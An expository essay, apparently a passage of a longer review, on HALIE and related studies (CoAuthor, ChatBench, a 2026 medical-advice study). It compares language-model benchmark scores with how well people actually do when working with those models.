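Section 2.5 recommends augmentation but doesn't explain how to check whether a tool augments the people who use it. The clinic's assistant might write excellent emails in a test and still waste the receptionists' time if they have to ask for three drafts to get a usable one. The year after the report, Lee and 17 co-authors proposed a way to measure this with HALIE, a framework for evaluating what happens when a person works with a language model (Lee, Srivastava et al., 2022, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*).

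### How HALIE works

Most tests of language models are non-interactive. A program gives the model a fixed question and compares its answer with the correct one. In HALIE, a person uses a system made up of a model, an interface and the logic between them, which determines what the model receives and what the user sees. In the crossword task, for example, the screen showed the player's whole conversation with the AI, but the system sent the model only the latest message. A player who typed "and the other one?" would probably have got a useless answer, however good the model was.

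Lee and colleagues describe the system formally. A state *s* is all the information the system needs at one moment, mainly the text on the screen. An action *a* is something the user does, such as typing a word or clicking "send". After each action the system updates the state, but if the action requires the model, the system first builds a prompt, queries the model and displays the answer. The interaction trace is the resulting sequence, (*s*₁, *a*₁), (*s*₂, *a*₂) and so on. Researchers could use a trace to count the drafts a receptionist asked for and see which sentences the receptionist deleted.

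HALIE extends ordinary evaluation in three ways. It covers the process as well as the final output, the user's own judgment as well as a third party's, and preference (such as enjoyment) as well as quality (such as accuracy). Preference and quality can differ because a reader may think a story is well written and still dislike it. Together, these three distinctions give eight kinds of measurement, of which ordinary benchmarks use only one, third-party judgments of the quality of the output.

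The experiments compared four models. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Davinci was GPT-3 without this extra training, and Jumbo came from AI21 Labs. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, used the models to hold conversations, answer multiple-choice questions, solve crosswords, summarize articles and write metaphors. This produced 1,015 traces.

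### Where scores and users disagreed

The multiple-choice task shows that a model can be more accurate than another on its own but less helpful to users. Each of 342 workers answered half of their questions with a model's help and half without. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models alone, but its users did as well as TextDavinci's and better than users of the other two. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci.

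Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals were in the minority. Across all subjects, TextDavinci's users were the most accurate, at 69% against 48% to 54% for the other models. Each subject also had only six questions, so one more correct answer would raise a model's own score on that subject by about 17 percentage points. The reversals show that the ranking can change, but they are weak evidence about how often it does.

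The summaries provide better evidence. Outside judges rated 89% of TextBabbage's summaries as consistent, meaning that everything in them followed from the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But users edited TextBabbage's summaries the most, changing about 16 words in each, compared with 12 for TextDavinci. They also rated TextDavinci as more helpful, at 4.2 out of 5 versus 3.4. This is probably because TextBabbage mostly copied from the articles. On average, each word in its summaries belonged to a copied passage of about 16 words, versus about 4 for TextDavinci. A copied sentence is nearly always consistent with the article, but it may be a poor summary.

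The trace shows changes during a session that a single score would miss. The system put each corrected summary into the next prompt as an example. Over ten articles, users gradually edited TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, which suggests that TextDavinci learned better from their corrections.

In the crossword task, users rated TextDavinci as the most helpful model, but it significantly improved their accuracy in only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it in another. Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. This is a good reason to keep third-party measures alongside users' opinions.

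The evidence on preference is the least convincing. In conversations, users rated TextDavinci above Davinci for making sense, being interesting and seeming human, but they objected to the same share of each model's replies, 9%, as making them not want to talk to the chatbot again. Lee and colleagues think Davinci compensated by being more specific. When a user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name in all five sample replies, while Davinci's replies varied more and included "This sentence is false." But the share of replies without this objection was between 87% and 91% for all four models, so the measure hardly separated them. When users rated whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again, TextDavinci scored somewhat higher, at 4.09 out of 5 against Davinci's 3.80.

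The study as a whole has other limits. Crowd workers have different incentives from someone writing to their own patients. Only 39 people took part in the summary task and 32 in the metaphor task, where users' ratings of the models didn't differ significantly. The models date from 2022 or earlier. In the 2023 journal version, Lee and colleagues speculate that the gap between scores and results with users has narrowed, because companies had begun to optimize their models for chat.

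### What the two texts share

Lee and colleagues first cite section 2.5 for the expectation that people will use language models more as the models improve and new uses appear. They cite it again to refer readers to the many fields that have studied how people interact with intelligent systems. Neither citation credits section 2.5 with the idea of measuring interaction.

Lee, Park and Bernstein, three of the six people who wrote section 2.5, also worked on HALIE. An appendix to the HALIE paper gives more detail on who did what than the 2021 report does for its jointly written sections. Lee led the project, its framing and the writing. Bernstein advised on the framing, and Park helped frame and analyze the conversation task. The paper also acknowledges feedback from Eric Horvitz, whose principles for mixed-initiative systems are cited in section 2.5.

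The two texts also address similar questions. Section 2.5 raises the question of who will count as the author of generated text, and Lee and colleagues asked users in HALIE's metaphor task whether the sentences felt like their own. Section 2.5 warns that people struggle to form a mental model of an unpredictable system, and HALIE examines how people adapt to one. Over the course of the multiple-choice task, users phrased fewer of their prompts as questions. One Davinci user found it better to type "cancer is caused by..." than to ask what causes cancer, which makes sense for a model that had only learned to continue text.

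Lee and colleagues measured only short sessions and left section 2.5's questions about lasting effects on language and culture to future research.

These points were already in section 2.5 in 2021. The section's example of a tool for writers was then a paraphrasing program, but by July 2022 it had been replaced with collaborative authoring and a citation of a new paper by Lee. In this case, Lee's later research influenced section 2.5, not the other way round.

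### What section 2.5 lacks

Section 2.5 proposes no measurement. It doesn't suggest what to record when someone uses a model, or how to compare two models by their users' experience.

The report discusses this outside the interaction section, in section 4.4, "Evaluation", by Rishi Bommasani, Kawin Ethayarajh and Omar Khattab. They argue that human-in-the-loop evaluation, in which people work with a model as part of the test, may be critical for assessing what it can generate and how it interacts. They warn that automated measurements may capture qualities such as factual correctness poorly. They also criticize leaderboards that rank models by a single number, since different groups care about different things. Bommasani later gave feedback on HALIE and helped write its review of related work.

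Section 4.4 therefore has a better claim than section 2.5 to have anticipated HALIE's method, but it anticipates only part of it. It mainly calls for people to explore what a model can do. Its example is GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, which researchers found by trying the model out and would probably have missed with ordinary tests. It proposes robustness, fairness, efficiency and environmental impact as extra criteria, but not whether the user enjoyed the work or felt in control. The call for broader evaluation could just as well lead to a test without users, such as HELM, a benchmark covering a wide range of tasks that Liang, Bommasani and many colleagues published in 2022. Lee and colleagues name HELM as an example of non-interactive evaluation.

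HALIE is also much narrower than section 2.5. It covers one person working with one language model, and Lee and colleagues note that it may need to be extended for several users. This leaves out the developer who builds the clinic's assistant and the online community that writes its own moderation rule. It also leaves out images and music, which section 2.5 discusses at some length. A patient who received an email is an end user in section 2.5, but could only appear in HALIE as a third-party judge of the email.

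### CoAuthor, the step between

Most of HALIE's method comes from *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022), the paper that the revised section 2.5 cites. In that study, 63 crowd workers wrote stories and essays with GPT-3. They used an ordinary text editor and pressed the tab key whenever they wanted suggestions, up to five at a time. They could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. Each session lasted at least ten minutes and began with a short text, such as an opening about a little pig who builds a house out of depleted uranium.

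The resulting dataset contains 1,445 sessions, which produced 830 stories and 615 essays. An average session produced 418 words, about 73% of them the writer's own. Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per session and accepted one 72% of the time. The editor recorded every keystroke, cursor movement and suggestion, so other researchers can replay a session.

Lee, Liang and Yang used these records to measure collaboration. One measure, equality, shows how evenly the writer and GPT-3 shared the turns. It is defined as 1 − |*H* − *M*| / (*H* + *M*), where *H* is the number of stretches of text the writer typed and *M* is the number of suggestions the writer accepted. A writer who typed eight stretches and accepted two suggestions would score 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Equality varied greatly between writers, with one averaging around 0.45 and another below 0.1, but much less between topics. An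 average over all writers would therefore describe few of them well.

They also looked for influence that the share of words doesn't show. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, such as a character's, and writers reused 20% of those names in their own sentences. Writers felt more ownership when they had written more of the text themselves, though the correlation was only 0.3. The amount of editing made almost no difference.

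In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang make two arguments that are close to both section 2.5 and HALIE. They object that most datasets for testing language models assume full automation instead of augmentation, and that they record the result of writing but not the process. HALIE's interaction trace follows CoAuthor's event records, and Lee and colleagues adapted the CoAuthor interface for three of HALIE's five tasks. *CoAuthor* doesn't cite the 2021 report, although Lee, Liang and Yang thank Chris Donahue, who co-wrote section 2.5, in the acknowledgments.

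In *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, a 2023 interview, Lee traces CoAuthor to a 2019 prototype for text infilling, in which a model fills gaps in an existing text. The prototype showed a short story with a box around each word, each sentence and the whole document, and users clicked on whatever they wanted the model to replace. Lee's team hadn't meant it as a creative tool, but Lee's lab mates had a lot of fun with it, which made Lee wonder how to measure fun or creativity. After GPT-3 came out, Lee was dissatisfied with the lack of concrete evidence for claims that new writing tools would make people write ten times faster.

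Lee doesn't mention the report in the interview, but that alone proves little, since the question was about CoAuthor and the answer was short. The date is more informative, because it means Lee was already thinking about how to evaluate such tools two years before the report. Most plausibly, section 2.5 and HALIE both grew out of the interests of Lee and a few colleagues. Section 2.5 anticipates HALIE's questions fairly well, but HALIE's method came mostly from CoAuthor.

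### Whether the gap persists

Later studies tested whether model scores still differ from results with users. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) repeated HALIE's multiple-choice experiment on a larger scale, using 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, which was also the source of HALIE's 30 questions. It tested GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

Chang and colleagues first tested the models in the usual way, making them answer with a single letter. These scores differed from the accuracy of people using the models by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer in ordinary text, the difference fell to 10 points. According to Chang and colleagues, the HALIE study had also used single-letter answers, so some of the gap it found may have come from the test format rather than the users.

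GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but only by 5 to 9 points when people used them. A company might reasonably choose the cheaper model because of that smaller gap. But GPT-4o still did better on average, so this is a weaker result than HALIE's reversals.

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question nearly word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. In others, users asked a related but different question or left out something important. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which users, with GPT-4o's help, got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. But users also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, and more than half of the answers people had got wrong alone became right with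 AI help.

The gap was much larger in a study of medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

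On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

Bean and colleagues found that information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because users hadn't described all the symptoms. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

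These results don't fit well with the guess that chat training had narrowed the gap, since all of these models came out after chatbots became popular. They also suggest that the gap can grow as models improve. If a model answers nearly everything correctly on its own, its accuracy can fall further when a user leaves out half the facts. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics fell when people were involved, while Llama's didn't.

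However, neither study tested a model from 2026. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, which would help with the failures that Bean and colleagues describe. The participants also played patients with symptoms they had only read about, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The title *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) suggests that the product around the model may matter too.

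Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Lee and colleagues suggested that language models might simulate users, as long as researchers had tested with real people at least once. Simulated users have had mixed results. In the medical study, simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly correlated with those of real people. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem at first, because their simulated user didn't make enough human mistakes. Training it on their recorded conversations raised the correlation with real users' accuracy from about 0.4 to about 0.64.
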